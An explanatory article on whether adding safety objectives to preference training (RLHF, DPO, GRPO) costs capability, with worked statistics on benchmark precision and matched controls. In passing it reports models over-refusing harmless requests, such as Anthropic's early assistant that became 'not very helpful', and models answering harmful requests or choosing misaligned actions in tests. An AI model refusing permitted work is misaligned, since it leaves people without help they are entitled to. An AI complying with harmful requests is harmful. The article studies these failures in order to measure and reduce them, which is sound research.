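# Whether safety objectives added to preference training have hidden costs

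## How safety objectives are added to preference training

Preference training teaches a language model from judgements of which answer to a request is better. It follows pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next word in a very large body of text, and it is a large part of what turns a text predictor into an assistant. Most developers want the assistant to be safe as well as helpful, so they add a safety objective, which may be an extra loss, reward, constraint, dataset or training stage. Many then run the usual benchmarks, find that the scores have not changed, and report that the addition had no downside. Whether they are right depends on what the benchmarks measure and on how the safety objective was added, because some methods keep helpfulness in the objective while safety improves and others drop it.

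Two people might ask an assistant which cleaning products give off poisonous gas when mixed, one in order to store them separately and the other in order to harm a flatmate. The same information answers both requests, but a good assistant gives it to the first person and withholds it from the second. Training has to produce both behaviours by adjusting a single set of model weights.

### Learning from preferences

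Those numbers are the model's parameters, written together as θ. A loss L(θ) is a score that is high when the model does badly on its training examples. The gradient ∇L(θ) points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest, so training takes many small steps the opposite way:

θ ← θ − η ∇L(θ)

The learning rate η sets the size of each step. All the objectives update the same parameters θ, so a step that changes the answer about the flatmate also slightly changes the answer about the cupboards.

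The simplest training of this kind is supervised fine-tuning. The developer supplies a good answer to each prompt, and the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to that answer. Preference training needs only comparisons. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which OpenAI described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), labellers ranked between four and nine answers to each prompt. OpenAI then trained a reward model on the rankings: a separate network that takes a prompt x and an answer y and returns a number r(x, y). For a preferred answer y⁺ and a rejected answer y⁻, its loss is

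−log σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) )

where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The loss falls as the preferred answer's score climbs above the other's. Only the difference counts, so the scores have no natural zero.

Next comes the reinforcement learning. The language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more probable. The full objective is

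maximize E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL( π_θ ‖ π_ref )

Here E is an average over prompts and answers, π_θ is the model in training, π_ref is a frozen copy from before this stage, and KL (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how much the probabilities the two models give to answers differ. The KL penalty, with strength β, keeps the model's output close to the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate. It also limits unwanted side effects, but only on average over the prompts in the training mix.

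Direct preference optimization (DPO) does without the reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from the known solution of the RLHF objective, in which the reward of an answer equals β log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) plus a term that depends on the prompt alone. Subtract the rewards of two answers to one prompt and that term cancels. Putting the result into the reward model's loss gives a loss on the language model itself:

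−log σ( β log[ π_θ(y⁺|x) / π_ref(y⁺|x) ] − β log[ π_θ(y⁻|x) / π_ref(y⁻|x) ] )

Each training step raises the probability of the preferred answer and lowers that of the rejected one, with the largest updates for pairs that the model still ranks in the wrong order. For the flatmate request, the preferred answer might be a refusal and the rejected one a list of products.

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek's researchers introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), stays with reinforcement learning but changes how training decides that an answer was good. Earlier practice was to train another large network to predict the reward an answer should get. GRPO instead samples a group of answers to the same prompt (64 in the original experiments) and compares them with each other:

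advantage of answer i = ( rᵢ − group mean ) / group standard deviation

Under GRPO, if four answers to a prompt earn rewards of 1, 1, 0 and 0, the mean and the standard deviation are both 0.5, so the advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1. Training then makes the first two answers more likely and the other two less likely. If all the answers to a prompt earn the same reward, all the advantages are zero, so a safety reward affects training only through prompts on which the model sometimes fails.

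### Five ways to add safety

The most direct way is to add a weighted loss term:

L(θ) = L_pref(θ) + λ · L_safe(θ)

Developers can add a safety term to the training loss, with a weight λ that sets how much it counts. *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a common version with two DPO losses, one on helpfulness judgements and one on safety judgements. Extra loss terms can also protect capability. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, OpenAI found that RLHF had lowered scores on some public language tests. To repair them, it added a term that favoured predicting ordinary pretraining text.

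A developer who uses reinforcement learning can add a second reward instead. The typical form, according to *Preference Orchestrator* (2025), is a weighted sum:

r(x, y) = w_H · r_H(x, y) + w_S · r_S(x, y)

If the scores for helpfulness and safety are added together, a dangerous answer can win by being helpful enough. Suppose that a full answer to the flatmate request scores 1 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, and a curt refusal scores 0.2 and 1. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, the dangerous answer wins by 0.60 to 0.52. At OpenAI, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) avoided this in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* by multiplying the two scores. The dangerous answer then scores 0, the curt refusal scores 0.2, and a refusal that also offers some safe help can score higher. At DeepSeek, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, trained one reward model for helpfulness and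 one for safety, but assigned each general prompt to one dataset or the other and scored its answers with only that dataset's reward model. No single answer then has to satisfy both reward models, though both still affect the same parameters.

A constraint treats safety as a limit:

maximize E[ r_H(x, y) ] subject to E[ c(x, y) ] ≤ d

where c is a harm score from a separately trained cost model and d is the most harm the developer will accept. Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, first wrote the limit for every possible answer, then relaxed it to an average because reinforcement learning could not easily guarantee the stricter form. An average can stay under the limit while a few answers go far over it.

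Mixed preference data leaves the loss formula alone. The developer adds pairs in which the preferred answer is the safer one. As *Explaining and Breaking the Safety-Helpfulness Ceiling via Preference Dimensional Expansion* (2026) points out for DPO, this comes to the same thing as a weighted sum of losses:

L(θ) = (1 − p) · L_help(θ) + p · L_safe(θ)

with p the share of safety pairs in the mix. So a developer who never chose a safety weight has one anyway. The share can be small: in the open training recipe of Olmo 3, which *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reproduces, the safety dataset CoCoNot supplies 2,203 of about 150,000 DPO pairs.

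The content of the preference pairs also matters. To train the reward model for *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), Nvidia built pairs in which the rejected answer was harmful if the prompt was unsafe, and a needless refusal if the prompt was safe. *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) compared two sources of preferred refusals. Refusals written by people, to which the model assigned low probability, inflated the refusal rate and caused catastrophic forgetting, a sharp loss of earlier learning. Refusals that the model itself had produced when prompted to refuse did not have these effects. The report gives no figures for the comparison, but it suggests that two safety objectives with the same formula can differ a good deal in their side effects.

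Last, the developer can finish one kind of training and then start another, as a separate later stage:

θ₀ → preference training → θ₁ → safety training → θ₂

The later stage may use any of the methods above. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) found that much published safety work on models that reason at length before answering uses only supervised fine-tuning on curated refusals.

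### Training together and training in turn

A weighted loss, a second reward, a constraint and mixed data all optimize helpfulness and safety at once. If a training step makes the model less helpful on the prompts in the mix, the damage counts against the objective, and later steps can undo it. A separate safety stage can't correct this damage in the same way unless the developer includes some of the old data or the old reward. The stage starts from θ₁, which holds what the model learned earlier, and nothing in the new loss preserves that learning except, in some methods, a KL penalty.

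The clearest demonstration that training on a new objective can erode an earlier skill comes from outside safety. In *DeepSeekMath*, researchers trained a small model on 400 billion tokens (word fragments) of code and then on 150 billion tokens of mathematics. Its score on the HumanEval programming test was 25.0% after the code stage and 12.2% after the mathematics stage. When they mixed the same quantities of code and mathematics in one stage, the score was 29.3%. However, the mixed model scored only 17.6% on the GSM8K set of school mathematics problems, compared with 21.9% for the model trained in two stages. The researchers guessed that a model of that size could not absorb both at once. This was continued pretraining, so the results are weak evidence of how large the effect is in preference training, but the same effect can occur whenever a new loss changes parameters that an earlier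 skill also uses.

Results with safety data are similar but harder to interpret. *Safety Tax* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned a reasoning model on 1,000 harmful questions paired with refusals. Before this training, the model gave harmful answers to 60.4% of harmful test questions and averaged 63.4% on three reasoning tests. Training on examples with a short, fixed line of reasoning cut harmful answers to 0.8%, but the reasoning average fell to 32.5%. Examples with long reasoning cut harmful answers only to 30.8%, and the average fell to 56.3%. *Safety Tax* interprets this as a trade-off between safety and reasoning. Some of the larger drop may have come from the short reasoning itself, since five passes over such examples could teach a model to stop thinking early on any question. Training a matched control on equally short answers to harmless questions would help separate this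 effect from that of the safety content. The experiment also used supervised refusal training in a later stage, so it does not show how adding a safety reward or a set of safety pairs to preference training would affect the model's other abilities.

Other training can also overwrite safety training. Huang and colleagues started from a model that had already become less safe during reasoning training. Before that stage, its base model gave harmful answers to 16.7% of the same questions. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) tested published checkpoints of Olmo 3 Instruct on SORRY-Bench and reports an unsafe-answer rate of 3.0% after supervised fine-tuning. The rate rose after DPO and ended at 3.9% after reinforcement learning. Both the data and the objectives changed between stages, so the comparison cannot show which caused the increase.

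Current developers combine the approaches. For *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), Nvidia included safety in one reinforcement learning stage with mathematics, code, chat and many other tasks. For *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), it trained jointly on a wide range of tasks because this "helps prevent regressions on individual tasks", but still ran RLHF afterwards as a separate stage. For DeepSeek-R1, Guo and colleagues used the helpfulness and safety rewards only in the last 400 of 1,700 steps, but kept training on reasoning problems throughout.

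### Where the objectives agree and where they clash

On most prompts, the most helpful answer is also safe. Fixing a bug or translating a letter well helps the user and harms nobody. The same is true of the cupboard request, since telling people which products to keep apart is useful and makes them safer. But for the flatmate request, the answer that most fully does what the user asked is also the most dangerous.

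Such prompts are few, but their wording is close to that of harmless ones, so a clash on them can spread. Tanwar and Atanasova (2026), in *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, trained small reward models on harmlessness judgements alone. On test prompts that call for a refusal, these models scored the right answer higher 98.7% of the time. On harmless prompts written to look dangerous, they did so only 5.8% of the time, while guessing between two answers would give 50%. The models had learned to score refusals higher. A language model trained on that reward would probably refuse to help the person with the cupboards.

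The opposite error is also possible. In an example from Yuan and colleagues, OpenAI's o3 received two requests for the same technical details about igniting a pyrotechnic material. It fully answered the one that read like an engineering exercise and refused the one with slightly more suspicious wording. Refusal training had taught o3 to judge the apparent intent of the request, whereas the multiplied reward scores the content of the answer.

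Because the objectives can clash, one number cannot rank the resulting models. Here are four imaginary ones, scored out of 100:

| Model | Helpfulness | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| A | 82 | 60 |
| B | 74 | 85 |
| C | 70 | 80 |
| D | 60 | 93 |

One model Pareto-dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. B dominates C. A, B and D don't dominate one another, because whichever is safer in any pair is also less helpful. These three form the Pareto front, the set of outcomes in which no objective can improve without another getting worse.

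Whether a developer reports a loss of helpfulness therefore depends on the starting model. A developer who trains C into B gains on both scores and can truthfully report no loss. A developer who starts from A ends up with the same model but loses eight points of helpfulness. The gain from C to B doesn't show that the objectives are compatible, because C had room to improve on both.

*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), on an open model from the company Reflection, reports what looks like a trade-off between refusing harmful requests and complying with harmless ones. Reflection trained a teacher model for safety and helpfulness, with safety tasks making up 5% of its reinforcement learning mix. During that stage, the teacher's refusals of harmful requests rose by 8.3% in relative terms, while its compliance with harmless requests fell by 10.5%, even though the safety tasks included harmless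 requests to prevent this. Reflection then trained a final model to imitate both this teacher and another trained for reasoning and agentic work. Refusals of harmful requests fell by 4.4%, and compliance with harmless requests rose by 9.9%. If each figure is relative to the stage before, the final model refuses about 3.5% more harmful requests than the version before reinforcement learning and complies with about 1.6% fewer harmless ones. Reflection did not report a run without the safety tasks, so how much they contributed to either change is unknown.

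## What a claim of no cost says and how to test it

Reflection would have needed a matched control to measure the cost of its safety tasks, meaning a model trained in the same way, on as much data and compute, but without those tasks. Training a control can take as much compute as training the model meant for release. Many reports therefore compare the finished model with an existing one, such as the checkpoint it started from or a model trained by another method, so the meaning of "no cost" varies between reports.

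Researchers call the loss in capability that a safety objective causes the alignment tax. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, define it as the difference between two scores on the same general tests:

alignment tax = score before safety training − score after safety training

A positive tax means a loss. The formula is easy to apply, but it attributes every change between the two measurements to the safety objective. Sun and colleagues themselves list other possible causes of a drop, including the choice of data, the optimizer settings and the sensitivity of the benchmark.

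### Four claims of no cost

Suppose that a model scores 70 on a set of general tests. Ordinary preference training raises it to 76, the same training with a safety objective gives 71, and a rival safety method gives 68. The developer of the 71-point model might make any of four claims:

| Claim | Comparison | True here? |
|---|---|---|
| No drop from the starting checkpoint | 71 against 70 | Yes |
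| No drop from a matched control | 71 against 76 | No |
| Better than a rival method | 71 against 68 | Yes |
| No cost anywhere | Every ability, on every kind of input | No |

The starting checkpoint and the control give opposite answers because the total change has two parts:

start − safe = (start − control) + (control − safe)

With these numbers, −1 = −6 + 5. The rest of the training raised the score by six points, and the safety objective lowered it by five. Conversely, if ordinary preference training lowers a score, a harmless safety objective will seem to have lowered it when the developer compares the final score only with the starting score.

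The right baseline depends on the decision. A company about to replace a deployed model should compare the new model with the old one to see whether users will lose anything. A researcher choosing between two safety methods only needs to compare them with each other. Only a comparison with the control, a model trained the same way without the safety objective, shows whether the objective itself reduces performance. A claim of no cost anywhere goes further than any of these comparisons because it covers abilities and inputs that nobody tested.

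### From unchanged scores to no cost

The argument "the scores did not fall, so safety was free" needs three premises:

1. The baseline is the model that the developer would have had without the safety objective.
2. The tests would have shown any loss large enough to matter.
3. The tests cover the abilities that users rely on.

If all three hold, the conclusion follows. A paper that reports only two columns of scores gives the reader no way to check them.

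The sensitivity of the benchmarks is often the least examined part of a claim of no cost. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) cites a review of 445 articles on benchmarks, only 16% of which used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. It also cites a study of 60 widely used benchmarks that found 29 highly saturated, meaning the best models' scores are close together. A small difference on such a benchmark is hard to interpret, and a real loss of ability may barely change the score.

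Even precise tests can miss harm to a model's abilities if they don't cover what people use the model for. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* reports that classification and question answering made up about 18% of what OpenAI's customers used its models for, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%. Public language benchmarks mostly tested classification and question answering, because a program can mark the answers. A model's writing could therefore have become much worse without lowering its benchmark scores.

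### What developers have claimed since 2021

The best-known measurement of the alignment tax comes from the same OpenAI paper, which compared the InstructGPT models with GPT-3, the pretrained model they came from. Preference training had lowered scores on SQuAD and DROP (reading comprehension), HellaSwag (choosing a plausible ending to a passage) and French-to-English translation. OpenAI then added a pretraining term to the objective, which repaired much of this loss and raised the HellaSwag score above GPT-3's, but the model still lagged behind GPT-3 on DROP, the second version of SQuAD and translation. OpenAI also tried a stronger KL penalty, which reduced the reward significantly and never fully restored the DROP or SQuAD scores.

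Anthropic's *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021) found that modest interventions such as prompting did "not compromise the performance of large models". *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), also from Anthropic, extended the claim to full preference training under the heading "Essentially No Cost to Performance". The researchers trained models on judgements of both helpfulness and harmlessness. Models with 13 and 52 billion parameters scored higher than their pretrained versions on language tests that gave no worked examples, and about the same on tests that gave a few. The exception was TriviaQA, a test of factual recall. Smaller models lost ability on a wide range of tests.

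The two results conflict less than they seem to. Bai and colleagues pointed out that InstructGPT included no harmlessness training, so its tax came from preference training in general and shows little about whether adding a safety objective lowers performance. Their own baseline was the raw pretrained model, which has never learned to answer questions on request. Preference training teaches this, which may raise a test score by more than the harmlessness data lowers it. Test format also affected the results, as listing the possible answers in the question tended to help large models and hurt small ones. Comparing the helpful and harmless models with the helpfulness-only models that Anthropic also trained would isolate the effect of the harmlessness data.

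Bai and colleagues found a cost that the language tests could not detect. In an early run, the model became "very difficult to red-team, but not very helpful", because it had learned that it could easily score well on harmful prompts by refusing to answer. (Red-teaming a model means trying to provoke it into harmful behaviour.) Anthropic partly fixed this by training on a larger share of helpfulness prompts.

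In 2026 *Alignment Pretraining* made a no-cost claim with a much better baseline. Its safety objective was a set of synthetic documents, about 1% of the pretraining data, in which AI systems behave well in difficult situations. When models with 6.9 billion parameters had to choose between an acceptable action and a misaligned one, adding the documents reduced the share of misaligned choices from 45% to 9%. The control model was the same size and was pretrained on the same ordinary text without the added documents. Both models then went through identical supervised fine-tuning and DPO before the capability tests.

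| Model | Average of seven tests | ARC-Easy | PIQA | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 0.49 | 0.85 | 0.66 | 0.53 |
| Documents added throughout | 0.45 | 0.74 | 0.55 | 0.51 |
| Documents added in the last tenth of training | 0.47 | 0.83 | 0.58 | 0.47 |
| Documents added in a short final stage | 0.47 | 0.83 | 0.63 | 0.47 |

The paper describes this as a "minimal safety tax" and a "marginal effect on general capabilities". Some individual scores fell much more than the average. Adding the documents throughout lowered scores by 11 points on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, and by 11 on PIQA, a test of physical common sense. Adding them late lowered scores by six points on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge. Scores for following instructions and recalling facts barely changed, and school mathematics scores improved slightly in the versions that added the documents late.

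ARC-Easy has more than 2,000 test questions, so an unlucky choice of questions can't explain a drop of 11 points, but an unlucky training run might. The researchers could do only one run of each kind, and the version with documents throughout also received its data in a different order. Ordinary variation between runs may therefore explain part of the drops, but the results don't support a claim of no cost. They show a small average loss, with larger losses on particular tests, in exchange for a large improvement in the actions the models chose.

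### What a matched control can show

*Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization* (Niu, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) contains an unusually clear example, although its main subject is different. It presents a method for keeping safety updates from disturbing other abilities, and compares it with three versions of plain DPO. All three started from Llama3-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, and used PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset in which people judged answers separately for helpfulness and for safety. The preferred answer was decided by helpfulness alone in one version, by safety alone in another, and by an equal mix of the two in the third.

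| Training | GSM8K accuracy | MMLU accuracy | HarmBench attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting checkpoint) | 75.4% | 63.8% | 7.5% |
| DPO on helpfulness only | 60.0% | 60.5% | 57.3% |
| DPO on safety only | 62.6% | 57.8% | 5.7% |
| DPO on an equal mix | 63.8% | 60.5% | 15.6% |

HarmBench is a set of harmful requests, and attack success is the share that the model answers harmfully, so lower is safer.

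The mixed version scored 11.7 points lower on GSM8K than the starting checkpoint. Training on helpfulness alone lowered the score by 15.5 points, so the safety labels did not cause the drop. The cause was something common to all the versions, perhaps the dataset's prompts and answers or the DPO settings. A developer who compared the mixed version only with the starting checkpoint could mistake the drop for a safety tax. The mixed version also did no worse than the helpfulness-only version on MMLU.

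The control also changes how safe the mixed version looks. Attack success doubled from the starting checkpoint to the mixed version, which looks like a failure. But training on helpfulness alone taught the control to comply with more than half of the harmful requests, so the mixed version looks like a large success by comparison.

The safety-only version scored 2.7 points below the helpfulness-only version on MMLU, so replacing all the helpfulness labels with safety labels may have caused a loss in performance that replacing half of them did not.

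Niu and colleagues ran the same comparison on Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and GSM8K scores hardly changed: 81.7% at the start, 80.2% with helpfulness labels, 80.7% with safety labels and 81.4% with the mix. A developer could report almost no cost against either baseline. But safety didn't improve, since attack success on HarmBench rose from 13.8% to 18.3% with safety labels alone and to 18.7% with the mix. A claim of no cost therefore needs evidence that the safety objective worked, because an objective that has no effect can easily leave other scores unchanged.

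These results show how misleading a comparison with the starting checkpoint can be. They come from DPO on one dataset and two fairly small models, so they don't show that safety labels are harmless in general.

### The Safety Tax study

The strongest-looking evidence for a tax comes from supervised refusal training. Huang and colleagues, whose *Safety Tax* results appeared above as averages, fine-tuned s1.1-32B, a reasoning model with 32 billion parameters. The refusals with short reasoning came from their own dataset, DirectRefusal, and those with long reasoning from an existing one, SafeChain. The separate scores show how unevenly the losses fell:

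| Model | AIME24 | GPQA | MATH500 | Average | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, before reasoning training | 16.7% | 40.4% | 65.2% | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| s1.1-32B | 40.0% | 58.6% | 91.6% | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| After DirectRefusal | 13.3% | 35.4% | 48.8% | 32.5% | 0.8% |
| After SafeChain | 30.0% | 51.5% | 87.4% | 56.3% | 30.8% |

AIME24 and MATH500 test competition mathematics, and GPQA tests graduate-level science. After five passes over the thousand short refusals in DirectRefusal, the model scored lower on all three than it had before it was trained to reason at length.

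The SafeChain result is more surprising because it appears to contradict the dataset's creators. Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2025) had reported in *SafeChain* that training on the full dataset "preserves performance across 6 reasoning benchmarks", and Huang and colleagues note that it had even raised some scores. However, Jiang and colleagues trained 7- and 8-billion-parameter models from the DeepSeek-R1 family, while Huang and colleagues trained a larger model of another origin on only a subset of the data, consisting of harmful questions.

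The origin of the model may matter most. When Huang and colleagues applied SafeChain to a 32-billion-parameter model that was also from the DeepSeek-R1 family, its GPQA score fell only from 55.6% to 54.5%. They suggest that the data did less damage because a DeepSeek-R1 model had written it, so it resembled this model's own output. Harmful answers also fell by less, from 50.7% to 42.1%. *Safety Tax* presents all three models as examples of a trade-off, but on the third, LIMO32B, SafeChain lowered the GPQA score from 49.5% to 41.4% while harmful answers rose slightly, from 29.5% to 30.5%.

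The study has no matched control, so all of these drops are measured from the starting checkpoint, and how much of each is due to the safety content is unknown.

### How small a loss the tests can detect

Even the size of the drop is uncertain. AIME24 has only 30 questions, so a fall from 40% to 30% means the model answered nine correctly instead of twelve.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a benchmark as a random sample from all the questions that it might have contained. The standard error of a score is then roughly how far the score would move if someone drew a fresh sample. For a model that answers a proportion p of n questions correctly, it is

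SE = √( p(1 − p) / n )

When models A and B take a test, and nobody has matched their answers question by question, the standard error of the difference is

SE(A − B) = √( SE_A² + SE_B² )

and a 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side of the observed difference. Applied to SafeChain's effect on s1.1-32B, this gives:

| Test | Questions | Observed drop | 95% interval for the drop |
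|---|---|---|---|
| AIME24 | 30 | 10.0 points (3 questions) | −14.0 to 34.0 |
| GPQA | 198 | 7.1 points (14 questions) | −2.7 to 16.8 |
| MATH500 | 500 | 4.2 points (21 questions) | 0.4 to 8.0 |

Only the interval for MATH500 excludes zero, and it would include zero after correcting for three comparisons. The interval for the reported average, −1.6 to 15.8 points, also includes zero. That average gives the 30 questions of AIME24 the same weight as the 500 of MATH500, so each AIME24 question moves it by 1.1 points. With every question weighted equally, the model gave 38 fewer correct answers out of 728, a drop of 2.7 standard errors. SafeChain therefore probably did harm this model's reasoning, but these tests are too imprecise to show whether the harm was slight or severe. The DirectRefusal drops are much larger than the noise on GPQA and MATH500, and are clear even on AIME24.

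The same arithmetic shows what a report of no loss is worth. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true drop of size δ, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, each model must answer about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2p(1 − p) / δ²

questions. For a drop of one point near 90% accuracy, p is 0.9 and δ is 0.01, so n is about 14,000. GSM8K has 1,319 test questions, and at the same accuracy it can reliably reveal only a drop of 3.3 points or more. HumanEval, which has 164 programming problems, needs a drop of about nine. Unchanged scores on HumanEval are compatible with a loss that any programmer would notice.

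A paired test does better with the same questions. The two models will find many of the same questions easy and many of the same questions hard, and those reveal nothing about the difference between them. The informative questions are the ones that only one model gets right. If the control alone answers a share b correctly and the safety-trained model alone answers a share c, then the drop is b − c and its standard error is

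SE = √( (b + c − (b − c)²) / n )

Suppose b is 3.5% and c is 2.5%. Detecting this one-point drop takes about 4,700 questions, a third of the number needed without pairing. Miller recommends pairing wherever practical. It should help particularly when comparing a safety-trained model with its control, because models from the same checkpoint tend to make the same mistakes.

Pairing requires per-question results, which a table of averages doesn't supply. Those results would make the GPQA drop after SafeChain statistically clear if the two models differed in correctness on at most about 50 of the 198 questions. They could not make the AIME24 drop clear. Even if the model lost exactly three questions and gained none, chance alone would produce a split that lopsided, in either direction, a quarter of the time.

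Other errors make published scores look more precise than they are. Test questions often come in groups, and those about the same passage are not independent. DROP, one of the tests on which InstructGPT's scores fell, has 9,622 questions in only 588 groups. Miller found that its correct standard error was about three times the one calculated as if the questions were independent, so DROP is about as informative as a thousand independent questions. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that standard errors in typical evaluations are 40 to 60% too small. Comparing many models also makes some differences look significant by chance. When *evalci* (2026) reanalysed a public comparison of several models and corrected for the number of comparisons, a third of the gaps between models next to each other in the ranking were no longer significant.

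### Showing that a loss is small

Failing to find a significant drop does not show that there is none, because a small test, such as one with 30 questions, can easily miss a real drop.

An equivalence margin shifts the burden of proof to the developer, who states before the experiment the largest loss that would count as no loss, such as two points. The claim then succeeds only if the confidence interval excludes losses of two points or more, so a small or noisy test makes the claim harder to support, not easier. With unpaired questions, accuracy near 90% and no true difference, a test needs about 2,800 questions for an 80% chance of ruling out a two-point loss at the usual one-sided 5% level, and about 11,000 for a one-point loss.

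Niu and colleagues include such a tolerance in their definition of the problem: safety training should keep general performance above the base model's score minus ε. They don't turn it into a statistical test, but their DPO results allow one. If their reported errors are standard errors, the comparisons with the helpfulness-only control are as follows:

| Version compared with the control | Change on GSM8K (95% interval) | Change on MMLU (95% interval) |
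|---|---|---|
| Equal mix | +3.8 (0.1 to 7.5) | 0.0 (−1.1 to 1.1) |
| Safety only | +2.6 (−1.1 to 6.3) | −2.7 (−3.8 to −1.6) |

With a margin of two points, the mixed version passes on both tests and on the paper's other five capability tests. The safety-only version passes on GSM8K but fails on MMLU. The mixed version is therefore a fairly good case of no drop from a matched control, although the evidence would be stronger if the margin had been chosen before seeing the results.

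The margin should depend on how people will use the model. A two-point drop on a trivia test may not matter, but failing 2% more often at each step is unacceptable for a model that carries out a hundred steps in a row. An average over several tests also needs a margin for each test, because otherwise a gain in one ability can hide a loss in another.

These intervals account only for the choice of questions. Training again with a different random seed, learning rate or safety weight would produce a somewhat different model. The simplest check is to train the control twice and compare the copies. If two models trained with the same recipe differ by three points, a three-point drop after safety training is little evidence of a cost. *A Calibrated Instrument* includes a similar null test, which compares two samples of output from one model, so the true difference is zero.

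### Incoherent answers and intended losses

Suppose that safety training leaves a model unable to write a sensible paragraph. When a user asks which cleaning products would poison a flatmate, the model produces broken phrases. An automatic judge may well mark this answer safe because it contains nothing dangerous, in which case the damage to capability has raised the safety score.

OpenAI found a possible case in its work on InstructGPT. Human labellers rated the model with only supervised fine-tuning as the least toxic, but they also rated it lowest for continuing the prompt sensibly and liked its answers least. OpenAI suspected that the model was giving very short or degenerate responses.

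The opposite error is also possible. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four small open models on harmless tasks. Some tasks called for a single letter or a yes or no, and models trained on these began answering harmful requests the same way. Llama Guard, a widely used safety classifier, labeled many of the meaningless one-letter replies unsafe. A researcher who looked only at its scores would have mistaken the incoherence caused by fine-tuning for dangerous behavior.

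A good experiment therefore measures coherence separately. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) does this in a study of emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow task leads to bad behaviour elsewhere. For twelve of their thirteen training datasets, the researchers also trained a control with the same prompts, settings and random seed but harmless answers. Judges scored every answer for coherence from 0 to 100, and only answers above 50 counted towards the rate of bad behaviour. The researchers also recorded refusals and capability separately. The controls showed almost no increase in bad behaviour, so neither the prompts nor fine-tuning as such can explain the increase in the other models. The same design would suit a study of safety training, with the safety data in place of the harmful answers.

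The last difficulty is that some losses are deliberate. In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model whose weights it planned to publish. InternetUA's *Щоб не озброїти хакерів* (2026) reports that Moonshot had removed cybersecurity material from the training text and the reinforcement learning tasks to make the model less useful to attackers. Such data filtering avoids teaching a skill, whereas preference training discourages its use. On Moonshot's own test of finding and exploiting software flaws, the model scored 81%, compared with 90.5% for a version without the filtering.

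Those 9.5 points shouldn't be counted as an alignment tax, because the filtering was meant to remove them. The measured loss also depends on the baseline. According to InternetUA, Moonshot says the filtered model is still better at cyberattacks than its predecessor, so a comparison with the previous Kimi model would have shown no loss.

A side effect would be a loss in something Moonshot wanted to keep, such as ordinary programming, which the company says it preserved. Researchers can check this by giving the filtered and unfiltered versions the same programming tests, leaving out questions that depend on the removed skill. Defensive security is harder to classify because finding a flaw to repair it takes much the same skill as finding one to exploit it. Moonshot argues that open models can help organisations check their own software, so some of the intended loss also harms those users.

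## Gradient interference between safety and helpfulness

After training, researchers can measure how much a safety objective hurt performance by comparing the model with a matched control. To find the cause of the harm, or to avoid it, they compare the gradients of the safety and helpfulness objectives. This approach comes from multi-task learning, in which one model is trained on several tasks at once. Researchers in that field often attribute poor results to gradient interference, in which a training step that improves one objective worsens another.

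### What one safety step does to capability

Let L_c be a capability loss, such as the loss on a set of mathematics problems, and let g_c be its gradient. Let g_s be the gradient of the safety loss. A training step on the safety loss alone moves the parameters by −η g_s. A second-order Taylor expansion gives the effect on capability:

change in L_c ≈ −η (g_c · g_s) + ½ η² (g_sᵀ H g_s)

The inner product g_c · g_s multiplies the two gradients parameter by parameter and adds up the results. The first term, the slope term, lowers the capability loss if the inner product is positive and raises it if the inner product is negative. H is the matrix of second derivatives of L_c and describes how the capability loss curves. The curvature term raises the capability loss wherever that loss curves upwards along the step, even if the inner product is positive.

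Most papers report the cosine, which is the inner product divided by the lengths of both gradients:

cos = (g_c · g_s) / (‖g_c‖ ‖g_s‖)

It runs from −1 for opposite directions to 1 for the same direction, and the usual definition of a conflict is a negative cosine.

Take a model with two parameters, a capability gradient of (3, 1) and a safety gradient of (−2, 2). The inner product is −6 + 2 = −4 and the cosine is −0.45, so the gradients conflict. PCGrad, a method from 2020, removes the conflicting part by projecting one gradient onto the plane at right angles to the other:

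g_s − [(g_c · g_s) / ‖g_c‖²] g_c = (−2, 2) + 0.4 × (3, 1) = (−0.8, 2.4)

With a learning rate of 0.1 and a curvature of 10 in each direction, the two safety steps compare as follows:

| Safety gradient | Slope term | Curvature term | Change in capability loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, (−2, 2) | +0.40 | +0.40 | +0.80 |
| Projected, (−0.8, 2.4) | 0 | +0.32 | +0.32 |

Projection removes all of the slope term but only a fifth of the curvature term. It also slows safety training, reducing the first-order drop in safety loss from 0.80 to 0.64.

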